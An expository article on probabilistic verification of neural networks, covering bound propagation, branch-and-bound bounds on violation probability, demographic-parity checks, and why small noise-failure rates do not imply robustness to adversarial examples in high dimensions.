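# Probabilistic verification of neural networks: robustness guarantees, provably correct synthesis, and what they establish

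## Verifying a neural network, and the places where probability enters

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on a whole set of inputs, whereas testing examines inputs one at a time. Probabilistic verification proves, or certifies statistically, how likely a network is to behave as specified. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces proofs about programs to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing showed that a small routine always computes the factorial of its input. Practical tools for verifying neural networks date from about 2017.

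### Networks, adversarial examples and specifications

A neural network is a function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers. An image classifier takes the brightness of every pixel and returns one score per class, and its decision is the class with the highest score. In between, the numbers pass through layers. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, write the output of layer i as

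z⁽ⁱ⁾ = σ(W⁽ⁱ⁾ z⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾), with z⁽⁰⁾ = x,

where x is the input, the matrix W⁽ⁱ⁾ and the vector b⁽ⁱ⁾ hold the weights that training has fixed, and σ is a simple nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, relu(t) = max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by zero. A network with this σ is piecewise linear: once it is clear which units have a positive argument and which do not, the rest is linear algebra.

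In the early 2010s, Biggio and colleagues and, independently, Szegedy and colleagues found that tiny deliberate changes to an input can change a classifier's decision (Brau, Piras and colleagues, *Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026). An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard photograph of a red traffic light that a network classifies as green after a single pixel changes colour. Such changes take little computation to find, but small ones rarely occur by chance, as Brau and colleagues note. A network can therefore pass many random tests and still have an adversarial example close to every input in the test set.

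What should a proof show, then? Nobody can write down in mathematics what it is to recognise a cat, as Albarghouthi points out, so verifiers work with narrower conditions. A specification, or property, is a precise condition that the outputs must meet for a stated set or distribution of inputs. The one that researchers study most concerns a perturbation ball, the set B(x, r) of all inputs within distance r of a given input x. Worst-case robustness at x with radius r means that

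for all x′ in B(x, r), the decision at x′ is the same as the decision at x.

A robustness claim depends on how distance is measured. Under the maximum distance, written ℓ∞, each pixel may change by up to r independently of the others. A typical radius for small colour images is 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. Robustness in this sense means only that the network's answer is stable, so if the network is wrong at x, a proof shows that it stays wrong throughout the ball.

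Other specifications cover a whole region of situations. The standard example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built on ACAS Xu, which is used in the annual contest between verification programs. It has 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. The five inputs are the distance between the two aircraft, two angles and two speeds. The five outputs are scores for the possible advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The network picks the advisory with the lowest score. One of the ten properties requires that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score when an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The contest applies four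 of the properties to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 questions. Researchers also use these networks to try out probabilistic methods, because a space with five inputs is small enough to divide finely.

### Sound, complete, and how a proof works

A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute that a network meets a specification. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) describes the two usual requirements, soundness and completeness. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false statement about the mathematical model it analyses, and complete if it proves or refutes every statement in finite time. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound.

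Both words describe a method, but the program that implements it can still have bugs. The organisers of the 2026 contest found that 94 results from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Computers also round numbers, which can change a result from one machine to another. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report counterexamples that violated a specification on one machine but not on another.

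Most current verifiers rest on bound propagation, which computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on the output by passing limits through the network layer by layer. Its simplest form is interval arithmetic. Take the function

f(x) = relu(x + 1) − relu(x)

for x between 0 and 1. Here x + 1 lies in [1, 2], and so does relu(x + 1), while relu(x) lies in [0, 1]. The smallest conceivable difference is 1 − 1 = 0 and the largest is 2 − 0 = 2, so interval arithmetic gives [0, 2]. In truth f(x) = 1 everywhere on the interval. The limits are valid but loose, because the calculation ignores the fact that both terms depend on the same x.

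Splitting the input interval tightens the bounds. On [0, 0.5] the two terms lie in [1, 1.5] and [0, 0.5], so their difference lies in [0.5, 1.5]. On [0.5, 1] they lie in [1.5, 2] and [0.5, 1], so their difference again lies in [0.5, 1.5]. The output is therefore at least 0.5 on the whole interval, which the calculation without splitting could not prove.

Branch and bound turns this into a procedure. The verifier keeps a list of input regions, takes one and bounds the output there. If the bounds prove the specification for that region, it drops the region. If they show that the specification fails throughout, any point in the region is a counterexample and the search ends. Otherwise it cuts the region in two and puts both parts back on the list. An empty list means that the specification holds. (With a running total of probability, the same loop can bound how often random inputs fail.)

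In the example, splitting the input into pieces of width w gives the bounds [1 − w, 1 + w] for f on each piece. Ten equal pieces prove that f is at least 0.9, but no finite number of pieces proves that f is at least 1, although this is true. Interval arithmetic with input splitting therefore needs some margin between the true minimum and the bound to be proved. Leading tools do better by carrying linear expressions in x through the layers. On [0, 1] both ReLUs have non-negative arguments and leave them unchanged, so the output expression is (x + 1) − x = 1, with no splitting needed.

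The difficulty returns when a neuron is unstable, that is, when its argument h can have either sign: l ≤ h ≤ u with l < 0 < u. Kwiatkowska and Zhang give the usual remedy, which encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

αh ≤ relu(h) ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

If the example is widened to x in [−1, 1], relu(x) becomes unstable, and interval arithmetic gives an output range of [−1, 2]. The lines with α = 1 give (x + 1)/2 ≤ f(x) ≤ 1, so the output range is exactly [0, 1]. With α = 0, the upper limit would have been 2. Because the tightness of the bounds depends heavily on the slope, α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the contest in 2025 and 2026, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. It also splits on neurons, not only inputs, by treating "argument positive" and "argument negative" as separate cases, in each of which the ReLU is exactly linear. With n unstable neurons,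 there can be 2ⁿ combinations of cases.

### How hard the problem is, and what current tools manage

That exponential growth reflects the difficulty of the problem itself. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a method that was fast on all of them could also quickly solve a very large class of search problems for which no fast method is known. One of these problems is finding a solution to a logical formula. For one benchmark in the contest, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester turned random logical formulas into ReLU networks. Each true-or-false variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. One output reaches 1 when the inputs satisfy the formula, and another rises above 0 when some input is neither 0 nor 1. The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0, so finding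 such an input, or proving that none exists, solves the formula.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and particular instances can be easy. Four tools solved all 100 of Manino's instances in 2026. Verification on ACAS Xu originally took from seconds to days, but α,β-CROWN now answers many of the questions in about two seconds.

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in both the 2025 and 2026 contests was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. In Ladner and colleagues' results, α,β-CROWN settled all 18 questions about it, some of which let only a single pixel vary. It settled 80% of 200 questions about CIFAR-100 image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and 63% of 60 deliberately difficult questions about networks trained to be easy to certify.

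The tool did less well on vision transformers, proving 123 of 200 instances even though the networks had only about 70,000 parameters. A rival tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. That figure calls for some caution because the benchmark's designers had removed the images for which they could find an adversarial example, so the remaining images are unlikely to expose a tool that certifies falsely.

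When exact analysis is infeasible, a network can be verified by sampling instead. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that offers both methods. Its probabilistic mode runs the network on sampled inputs and draws a statistical conclusion. The computing time depends on how long the network takes to run and hardly at all on its architecture. The result is a probabilistic guarantee, whose meaning depends on what the probability refers to.

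### Six things a probabilistic guarantee can mean

Researchers use the phrase "probabilistic guarantee" for at least six kinds of statement. The numbers in these examples are invented.

| Where the probability lies | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Random inputs | "For encounters from this distribution, the network gives a forbidden advisory at most once in 10,000." |
| The tester's samples | "At most one time in 1,000 will our random test lead us to certify a network that falls short of the requirement." |
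| Noise added to the classifier | "Add random noise to this photograph, and the network outputs 'stop sign' at least 90% of the time." |
| The weights | "Draw the weights at random from this distribution, and with probability at least 95% the network gives one decision throughout this ball." |
| The events of a random environment | "In this model of the wind, the controller lands the drone without a collision with probability at least 99%." |
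| Degree of belief | "Given the design, the proofs and the tests, I am 95% sure that the network fails less than once in 10,000 encounters." |

Guarantees often combine the randomness of inputs with the randomness of samples, as in "a violation probability of at most 1 in 10,000, with 99.9% confidence". The violation probability is the chance that an input from the stated distribution breaks the specification, and the tolerance ε, here 1 in 10,000, is its upper limit. The remaining 0.1% is the failure chance δ, the chance that an unlucky sample makes the procedure certify something false. Boetius and colleagues bound the violation probability by proof, so they need no δ. They describe methods that accept a δ as "probably sound".

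A confidence of 99.9% means that the procedure errs in at most 0.1% of runs, whichever network it is applied to. It does not mean that a particular certificate is 99.9% likely to be correct. That probability also depends on how likely the certified property seemed before the test, so calculating it requires a prior probability and Bayes' rule.

Unlike the distribution of random inputs, the distribution of added noise is chosen by the designer and known exactly. In randomized smoothing, the main technique of this kind, a new classifier outputs the majority vote of the old one over many noisy copies of the input. If the majority is large enough, the new classifier's decision cannot change within some distance of the input, called the certified radius. This is a worst-case guarantee that covers every input within that radius, but in practice the vote has to be estimated by sampling, so the guarantee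 again has a failure probability δ.

Bayesian neural networks have random weights, described by a probability distribution instead of fixed values. Weights can be uncertain without being random, however. Tumlin and colleagues also verify networks in which each weight may be off by a bounded amount, for instance after rounding to fewer bits, and their proofs hold for all weights within the bounds.

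When a network acts repeatedly, as a controller does, chance can enter at each step. Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis*, discusses the reach-avoid probability, which is the chance that a controlled system reaches its goal without first entering a forbidden region. If the controller and the starting point are both fixed, this probability comes entirely from the model of the surroundings.

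Even when the source of the probability is clear, word order can change the claim. Take a Bayesian classifier, a picture of a stop sign and a perturbation ball around it, and compare:

- With probability at least 99% over the weights, for all images in the ball, the output is "stop sign".
- For all images in the ball, with probability at least 99% over the weights, the output is "stop sign".

The "With probability" version implies the "For all" version, but the reverse fails. Suppose there are 100 equally likely settings of the weights, the ball divides into 100 patches, and network k errs only on patch k. Any given image is then classified correctly by 99 of the 100 networks, so the "For all" version is true. But no network is right on the whole ball, so the probability in the "With probability" version is zero. An attacker who must pick an image before the weights are drawn succeeds one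 time in a hundred, while one who sees the weights first always succeeds. Kwiatkowska's definition of safety for Bayesian neural networks limits the probability that an adversarial example exists anywhere in the region, so it covers the attacker who sees the weights.

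## Bounding the probability that a random input violates a property

A worst-case verifier stops at the first counterexample. That is often uninformative, because users already expect some counterexample to exist and want to know how common such inputs are. If the inputs follow a known distribution, a verifier can compute guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability of a violation.

### The problem and its difficulty

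Let D be the distribution of inputs and f the network. Let g(x, f(x)) be a score that is negative exactly when the input x violates the specification. For the ACAS Xu rule that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score, g is the score of that advisory minus the lowest of the other four. The violation probability is

p = P[g(x, f(x)) < 0], with x drawn from D,

and the task is to compute numbers ℓ and u such that ℓ ≤ p ≤ u. If u ≤ ε, the network meets the tolerance ε. If ℓ > ε, it does not. Otherwise the verifier has to narrow the gap u − ℓ.

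Computing p exactly is a counting problem. A logical formula with n true-or-false variables can be turned into a network, much as Manino did for the competition, so that an input violates the property when it satisfies the formula. If each variable is 0 or 1 with equal probability, p is the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ, so computing p also gives the number of solutions and shows whether any exist. Counting solutions can be hard even when it is easy to tell whether one exists. If every clause of the formula has only two variables, a computer can find a solution quickly, but nobody knows a fast way to count them all.

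Computer scientists call this class of counting problems #P. Marzari and colleagues proved in 2023 that computing p for uniformly distributed inputs is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class. Boetius and colleagues note that the general problem is therefore #P-hard, or at least as hard as every problem in #P, but that this does not determine which instances are solvable in practice.

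### Branch and bound with a running total

The algorithm of Boetius and colleagues adapts the branch-and-bound loop from worst-case verification. Stated for the violation probability, it runs as follows.

1. Start with one box that contains every possible input, and with ℓ = 0 and u = 1.
2. Take the undecided box that has the highest probability under D.
3. Use bound propagation to compute guaranteed limits on g over this box.
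4. If the upper limit is negative, every input in the box is a violation, so add the box's probability to ℓ. If the lower limit is at least zero, no input in the box is a violation, so subtract the box's probability from u. Otherwise cut the box in two and put both halves back on the list.
5. Report ℓ and u, and return to step 2.

The bounds are sound throughout the run. The boxes do not overlap, so their probabilities can be added. The boxes counted in ℓ contain only violations, and those subtracted from u contain none. The gap u − ℓ is the total probability of the undecided boxes, which is why the algorithm takes the most probable one first. However, the program does not correct for rounding errors when it adds probabilities, though the authors think it could.

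Step 4 requires the exact probability of a box. If the inputs are independent, this is the product of each input's probability of falling in its interval. Mixtures of such distributions also work, and so do Bayesian networks, which build a joint distribution out of conditional ones. Correlated Gaussian inputs have to be written as a linear function of independent Gaussians, and that function is added to the network as an extra first layer. If an input has no upper limit, the algorithm cuts its range at 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, until the remaining tail has almost no probability.

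The bounds converge to p under four conditions:

- The limits on g become exact as a box shrinks to a point.
- Every box with positive probability gets its turn.
- The algorithm keeps cutting along every input.
- The boundary, where g is exactly zero, has probability zero.

The undecided boxes then concentrate around the boundary, and their total probability tends to zero. The algorithm therefore proves or refutes "p ≤ ε" in finite time, unless p equals ε exactly, in which case the bounds may remain on either side of ε forever.

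The rule for choosing where to cut the box affects how many problems can be solved in a given time. The simplest rule halves the longest side. Boetius and colleagues prefer a look-ahead rule, which tries a cut along each input, runs fast interval arithmetic on the halves and keeps the most promising cut. On 18 fairness problems with a limit of 15 minutes each, the longest-side rule solved 8 and the look-ahead rule solved all 18. The convergence proof does not cover the look-ahead rule, because it may stop cutting along some input. Using the longest-side rule at every tenth level of splitting restores the proof, and this combination also solved all 18 problems, slightly more slowly.

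### A worked example, and the cost of more inputs

Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are uniform on the unit square and a violation occurs when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.4. The violating inputs form a right triangle with legs of length 0.6, so p = 0.6²/2 = 0.18.

A 4×4 grid divides the square into boxes of probability 1/16 each. Within a box, the sum x₁ + x₂ is smallest at the lower left corner and largest at the upper right corner. Only the top right box has a smallest sum above 1.4, at 1.5, so ℓ = 1/16 = 0.0625. Ten boxes are safe because their largest sums are at most 1.25. The other five are undecided, so u = (1 + 5)/16 = 0.375.

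On an 8×8 grid, 6 of the 64 boxes violate the property everywhere and 9 are undecided, so the violation probability lies in [0.094, 0.234]. A 16×16 grid narrows the interval to [0.141, 0.215]. Each refinement roughly halves the gap between the bounds but quadruples the number of boxes.

Branch and bound examines fewer boxes because it splits only the undecided ones. If it splits each of these into quarters, it reaches the 8×8 grid's bounds after examining 37 boxes instead of 64, and the 16×16 grid's bounds after 73 instead of 256.

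The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Eight divisions per input make 8⁵ = 32,768 boxes in the five dimensions of ACAS Xu. A small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 dimensions, so the same grid would have 8⁷⁸⁴ boxes, or about 10⁷⁰⁸. Even halving the range of each pixel once gives about 10²³⁶. Cutting only near the boundary does not solve the problem, since a boundary in n dimensions has n − 1 dimensions and can pass through roughly 8ⁿ⁻¹ boxes. The method scales better when the output depends on only a few of the inputs, because a good cutting rule then divides only those.

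### Results with two, five and nine inputs

The best-known speed comparison involves only two varying inputs. Boetius and colleagues took one ACAS Xu network and 25 randomly chosen situations. In each situation they let the first two inputs vary uniformly, by up to 5% of their full range in either direction, and held the other three fixed. They bounded the probability of each of the five advisories, for a total of 125 problems, and stopped on each problem when the upper and lower bounds were at most 0.1 percentage points apart. The problems took 21 seconds on average and 209 seconds at most, on a ten-year-old desktop processor. An earlier program, SpaceScanner, averaged 33 minutes on problems of the same design. That figure comes from its developers, who used a faster machine and different starting situations, so the ratio is only approximate.

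Progress is slower when all five inputs vary. Property 2 of the ACAS Xu benchmark concerns a distant intruder that flies much more slowly than the aircraft. It requires that "clear of conflict" not be the least preferred advisory, which is the one with the highest score. The table gives bounds on the probability of violating Property 2 and Property 7, another of the benchmark's ten properties, for one network each under uniform inputs.

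| Running time | Property 2, network 4-3 | Property 7, network 1-9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 seconds | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0% to 98.71% |
| 1 minute | 0.61% to 2.26% | 0% to 87.29% |
| 10 minutes | 0.96% to 1.92% | 0% to 51.66% |
| 1 hour | 1.12% to 1.75% | 0% to 30.45% |

The exact probability of violating property 2 is 1.43%, which another program took almost nine hours to compute. An hour of branch and bound shows that violations occur but are uncommon. For property 7, the bounds after an hour still allow any probability from zero to nearly a third. The convergence theorem guarantees that the gap between the bounds will close, but not how long this will take.

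Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, try to place the cuts better. Their program takes the most probable undecided box, runs the network on sample points inside it and keeps mainly those whose outputs lie close to the boundary between safe and unsafe. It then fits a regression tree to these points, which is a sequence of cuts that separates points with different outputs. These cuts divide the box into smaller ones, and bound propagation checks each of them. The samples only guide where to cut, so the bounds are as certain as before.

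They compared the method with ProbStar, which Tran and colleagues published in 2023. ProbStar passes sets of inputs through the network symbolically and splits them at every unstable ReLU. This keeps the relation between input and output exact, but it works only for ReLU networks. On nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian inputs, the regression trees always left a smaller gap (0.015 to 0.076, compared with 0.046 to 0.120 for ProbStar) and took less time.

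ProbStar was nevertheless better at showing that violations exist. For network 1-6, the trees bounded the violation probability between 0 and 1.5%, and ProbStar between 0.3% and 6.6%. Both intervals are guaranteed to contain the true probability, so it must lie in their overlap, from 0.3% to 1.5%. Li and colleagues tried 250 settings of their program on this network, so the result may make their method look better than it is.

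The other test was a controller for landing a rocket, whose nine inputs cover position, velocity, tilt, rotation and the previous control commands. Two properties each require the controller to counter the tilt when the rocket leans 6 to 20 degrees to one side. The gaps between the bounds, with running times on a single processor thread, were as follows.

| Network and property | ProbStar | Regression trees |
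| --- | --- | --- |
| Network 0, property 1 | 0.72 (418 s) | 0.65 (172 s) |
| Network 0, property 2 | 0.83 (598 s) | 0.26 (85 s) |
| Network 1, property 1 | 0.55 (438 s) | 0.23 (71 s) |
| Network 1, property 2 | 0.36 (320 s) | 0.08 (23 s) |

We can conclude very little about the controller from a gap of 0.65. The gap is this wide partly because of the stopping rule. Both programs set aside any box or branch with a probability below 0.001, and about 650 such boxes are enough to add up to 0.65. A longer run with a lower cut-off might have narrowed the gap, but the paper reports none.

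### Why plain branch and bound timed out

Li and colleagues also ran plain branch and bound on the nine ACAS Xu networks, and it exceeded two hours on every one. The average of 21 seconds comes from an experiment that has little in common with this one apart from the family of networks, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

The fast runs varied two inputs uniformly around a given situation. The slow runs tested property 2 and varied all five inputs with a Gaussian distribution. (The two papers describe that property differently. In the 2026 paper, a violation occurs when "clear of conflict" has the lowest score rather than the highest.) The slow runs also always halved the longest side, a rule that had solved only 8 of the 18 fairness problems.

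The stopping rule made matters worse, because the program had to continue until no undecided box had a probability above 0.00001. The paper gives no bounds for runs that hit the time limit, although branch and bound has valid bounds from the first second. In a further experiment, on networks with a smooth activation function instead of the ReLU, Li and colleagues stopped both methods after 30 minutes and recorded the bounds. The gap between the bounds was 0.016 to 0.23 for plain branch and bound and 0.014 to 0.078 for the regression trees. The trees are clearly better, but by much less than the time-outs suggest.

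The cutting rule may not explain all of the remaining difference. When Li and colleagues replaced their own rule with halving the longest side, the tree program still finished the ACAS Xu problems in under five minutes on average, with an average gap of 0.065. On the rocket lander, the same change raised the average gap from about 0.25 to 0.92.

### Bounds without splitting

For images, splitting is hopeless, but a single pass of bound propagation can already yield a bound on the violation probability. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, consider an image x₀ with random noise of at most r on each pixel. Bound propagation supplies a linear function that never exceeds g within this range:

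A·x + d ≤ g(x, f(x)).

A violation can occur only where the left-hand side is negative. That side is a weighted sum of random numbers, and probability theory offers ready-made limits for such sums. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel and symmetric around zero, Hoeffding's inequality gives

p ≤ exp(−m² / (2r²‖A‖₂²)), where m = A·x₀ + d must be positive.

Here ‖A‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A worst-case proof from the same linear function needs m > r‖A‖₁, where ‖A‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. For 784 pixels, each with weight 1/784, the worst-case proof requires m > r, whereas m = 0.16r is enough to bring p below 1 in 10,000. The worst-case requirement is stricter because an adversary can push all the pixels in the harmful direction at once, while independent noise mostly cancels out.

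Real gains are smaller, because the linear function gets looser as r grows. With one bounding technique for ReLU networks, Weng and colleagues report that accepting a violation probability of 0.01% raises the certified radius by 76% for a two-layer network that reads handwritten digits, and by 11% for a seven-layer network that classifies colour photographs. The remaining 99.99%, which they call a confidence, is a probability over the noise and is unrelated to δ. It is unclear how much these gains mean, because the paper describes experiments in which the noise never exceeds the worst-case radius, and no violation can occur within that radius.

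The paper's formula for Gaussian noise is only an approximation, because the linear function is valid within the range r and Gaussian noise is unbounded. Weng and colleagues therefore choose the variance so that r equals three standard deviations, which keeps 99.7% of the noise within range. But that percentage applies to a single pixel. If 784 pixels vary independently, all of them stay within three standard deviations in only about 12% of cases.

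Sometimes not even the shape of the distribution is known. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, need only the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the n inputs. By a version of Chebyshev's inequality, whatever the distribution, the input lies with probability at least 1 − ε in the ellipsoid

(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ≤ n/ε.

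If the network is safe on this whole ellipsoid, the violation probability is at most ε. To check this, the method replaces each ReLU with quadratic conditions that its input and output always satisfy. This turns the check into a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem that standard software solves.

Because the method assumes so little about the input distribution, its ellipsoid is very large. With two inputs and ε = 0.05, it extends 6.3 standard deviations from the mean, compared with 2.4 if the inputs are known to be Gaussian. With ε = 0.0001, the figures are 141 and 4.3. Few networks satisfy the property that far from their usual inputs. The method also gives no lower bound on p, since it counts everything outside the ellipsoid as a possible violation. Fazlyab and colleagues tested it on random networks with two inputs and one hidden layer of up to 50 neurons, so its performance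 on trained networks of useful size remains an open question.

### Verifying a ratio: demographic parity

Some specifications compare several probabilities. Suppose that a network decides who gets a loan. Demographic parity, a common definition of fairness, requires that

P[yes | disadvantaged] / P[yes | advantaged] ≥ γ,

where γ is often 0.8. By the definition of conditional probability, the left-hand side equals (p₁p₄)/(p₂p₃), where p₁ is the probability that an applicant is disadvantaged and gets a yes, p₂ the probability of being disadvantaged, and p₃ and p₄ the same two quantities for the advantaged group. Boetius and colleagues run branch and bound on all four in parallel and apply interval arithmetic to the ratio.

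In an invented example, both groups have probability 0.5, so the ratio is p₁/p₃. If p₁ lies in [0.20, 0.24] and p₃ in [0.26, 0.30], the ratio is between 0.67 and 0.92, so it may or may not reach 0.8. Further splitting might narrow the intervals to [0.225, 0.230] and [0.270, 0.275]. The ratio is then at least 0.225/0.275 ≈ 0.818, which proves that it reaches 0.8.

The 18 fairness problems above come from FairSquare, a verifier that Albarghouthi and colleagues published in 2017. They concern tiny networks that use two or three inputs, such as age and years of education, to predict whether someone has a high salary. FairSquare solved 14 of the problems within 15 minutes each, while branch and bound solved all 18 in under a minute each.

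Boetius and colleagues tested the limits of their method on a harder series of problems built from US census data, with one to eight variables per person. Their program took 22 minutes for seven variables, which allow 31 million combinations, and did not finish within an hour for eight, which allow 2.4 billion. Network size hardly affected the running time. With four variables, verifying a network of 10,000 neurons took about as long as verifying one of ten, probably because the larger network had not learned a more complicated boundary.

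The input distributions in the FairSquare problems give some probability to people of negative age. Boetius and colleagues repeated the tests with every input restricted to a realistic range. One network had satisfied demographic parity under all three original distributions, but the program proved that it violates parity under the realistic versions of two of them. Each result is correct for the distribution used, but verification does not establish which distribution describes the actual applicants.

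## Whether a small violation probability counts as robustness

Suppose a verifier proves that a random input violates a specification with probability at most 1 in 10,000. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the network robust. Some argue that only the frequency of failures matters in ordinary use. Others call a network robust only if an attacker cannot reach any failure. These views conflict because, when each input has thousands of values, a failure can be very improbable and still very close to the original input.

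### The argument for a probability

Mangal, Nori and Orso set out the case for a probabilistic definition in *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019). Their argument has three premises:

- In ordinary use, inputs come from some real-world distribution, and nobody picks them to cause a failure.
- A failure on an input that almost never occurs may be acceptable.
- Worst-case robustness ignores how likely inputs are. Around one given input it is often too strong for this reason, and also too weak, because it covers no other inputs. As a requirement on all inputs at once, it is intractable to check and real networks are likely to violate it.

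They conclude that robustness should hold with probability at least 1 − ε. In their definition, x and x′ are two random inputs from the distribution D, and

P[ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ k‖x − x′‖, given that ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r ] ≥ 1 − ε.

In words, if two random inputs happen to be close, their outputs are nearly always close too.

The third premise is partly right. Any classifier that assigns more than one label on a connected set of inputs has a boundary with inputs just on either side of it, so only a constant classifier can be robust everywhere. But the contest results show that the premise is out of date for robustness around single inputs, although the proofs cover only small radii.

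*Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, by the same authors, also argues that because training is random, a trained network is very unlikely to be correct on every input. That is a reason to expect failures, but it doesn't show that they are harmless.

The definition is also hard to use in practice, because two independent random images are almost never close enough to meet the condition ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r. Most later work instead fixes one input, adds random noise and measures the probability that the decision stays the same. In the survey *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, Zhao (2025) calls this probability the input's local probabilistic robustness.

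The security objection concerns the first premise. An attacker chooses the input and needs to find only one failure, so the probability of the set of failures does not limit the attacker's success. Mangal and colleagues explicitly restrict their proposal to non-adversarial settings, so the objection limits where their conclusion applies but does not refute it.

### A flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions

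A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, each between 0 and 1. Suppose the classifier's decision changes at a flat boundary whose straight-line distance from the image is 1. Now add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.25 to each value, and ignore the fact that some values will leave the permitted range. (From here on, σ is the size of the noise and no longer the network's nonlinear function.) The typical length of the noise is

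σ√n = 0.25 × √3072 ≈ 13.9,

almost 14 times the distance to the boundary. But only movement perpendicular to the boundary brings the image closer to it. Gaussian noise is alike in all directions, so its component in this one direction is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation 0.25. To cross the boundary, this number must exceed 1, which is four standard deviations. The probability is

p = Φ(−1/0.25) = Φ(−4) ≈ 0.00003,

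where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below t. About one noisy copy in 32,000 crosses the boundary.

An attacker who knows the right direction needs a push of length 1 to cross the boundary. If the push is spread evenly over the image, each value changes by 0.018, less than five steps on the usual 0–255 brightness scale. The noise changes each value by fourteen times as much but almost never crosses the boundary, because typically only about 1/55 of its length points in that direction (√3072 ≈ 55).

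With more input values, the noise gets longer but no more likely to cross:

| Number of input values | Typical length of the noise | Push an attacker needs | Probability that noise crosses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.43 | 1 | 0.00003 |
| 3,072 | 13.9 | 1 | 0.00003 |
| 150,528 (a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels) | 97 | 1 | 0.00003 |

Noise spread uniformly over a perturbation ball gives an even starker result. In a ball of radius 2 around the small image, the boundary passes halfway between the centre and the edge, so worst-case robustness fails, yet less than 10⁻¹⁹⁰ of the ball's volume lies beyond the boundary.

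Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use the formula in reverse. If noise crosses a flat boundary with probability p, the distance to the boundary is

d = −σΦ⁻¹(p).

An error rate of 1% under noise with σ = 0.1 therefore puts the nearest failure at distance 0.23, while the noise itself has length 5.54 in 3,072 dimensions. To move the failure out to distance 1, the error rate would have to fall to about 10⁻²³, far too low to measure by running the network on random noise. (Randomized smoothing builds a classifier for which noise statistics do yield a worst-case guarantee.)

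Real networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on image classifiers. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors and used a gradient-based attack to search for the nearest misclassified image. For most images, the distance was close to the prediction for a flat boundary. The largest deviation came from a network trained on adversarial examples, where the misclassified images were farther away than predicted.

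The formula can be badly wrong for a single image. One network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at distance 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. When any wrong label counted, however, the attack found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

### What concentration in high dimensions adds

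The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related result without assuming a flat boundary. If a noisy copy is a failure with probability p < 1/2, then at least half of all noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(p) of a failure. A flat boundary is the most favourable case. In the example, a push of length 1 is enough to reach a failure from at least half of the noisy copies. The theorem does not cover the clean image at the centre, which may be farther from any failure.

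This is an instance of concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost all of the probability lies close to any set that is not too small. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, 2018) applied this idea to classifiers in an early experiment known as "adversarial spheres". They trained a network to distinguish two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. The network made no errors on 20 million random points. An attack restricted to the inner sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

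A simpler network in the same study shows how this can happen. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid with one coefficient for each of 500 axes, and it classifies every point correctly only if all the coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, most of the coefficients were outside this range, yet the network again made no errors on 20 million random points. A random point has a small component along every axis, so the errors in the coefficients average out. An attacker can cause a misclassification by moving the point along the axis whose coefficient is furthest off.

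Gilmer and colleagues also proved that, for any classifier of the spheres that misclassifies a fraction p of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − p)/√n, where n is the dimension. In 500 dimensions, reducing the error rate from 1% to one in ten million raises this bound only from 0.10 to 0.23.

The limit does not apply to a classifier with no errors, and such classifiers exist for the spheres. The ellipsoid network became perfect with unlimited training data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) responded to the experiment with a method that builds a near-perfect robust classifier from a modest number of points.

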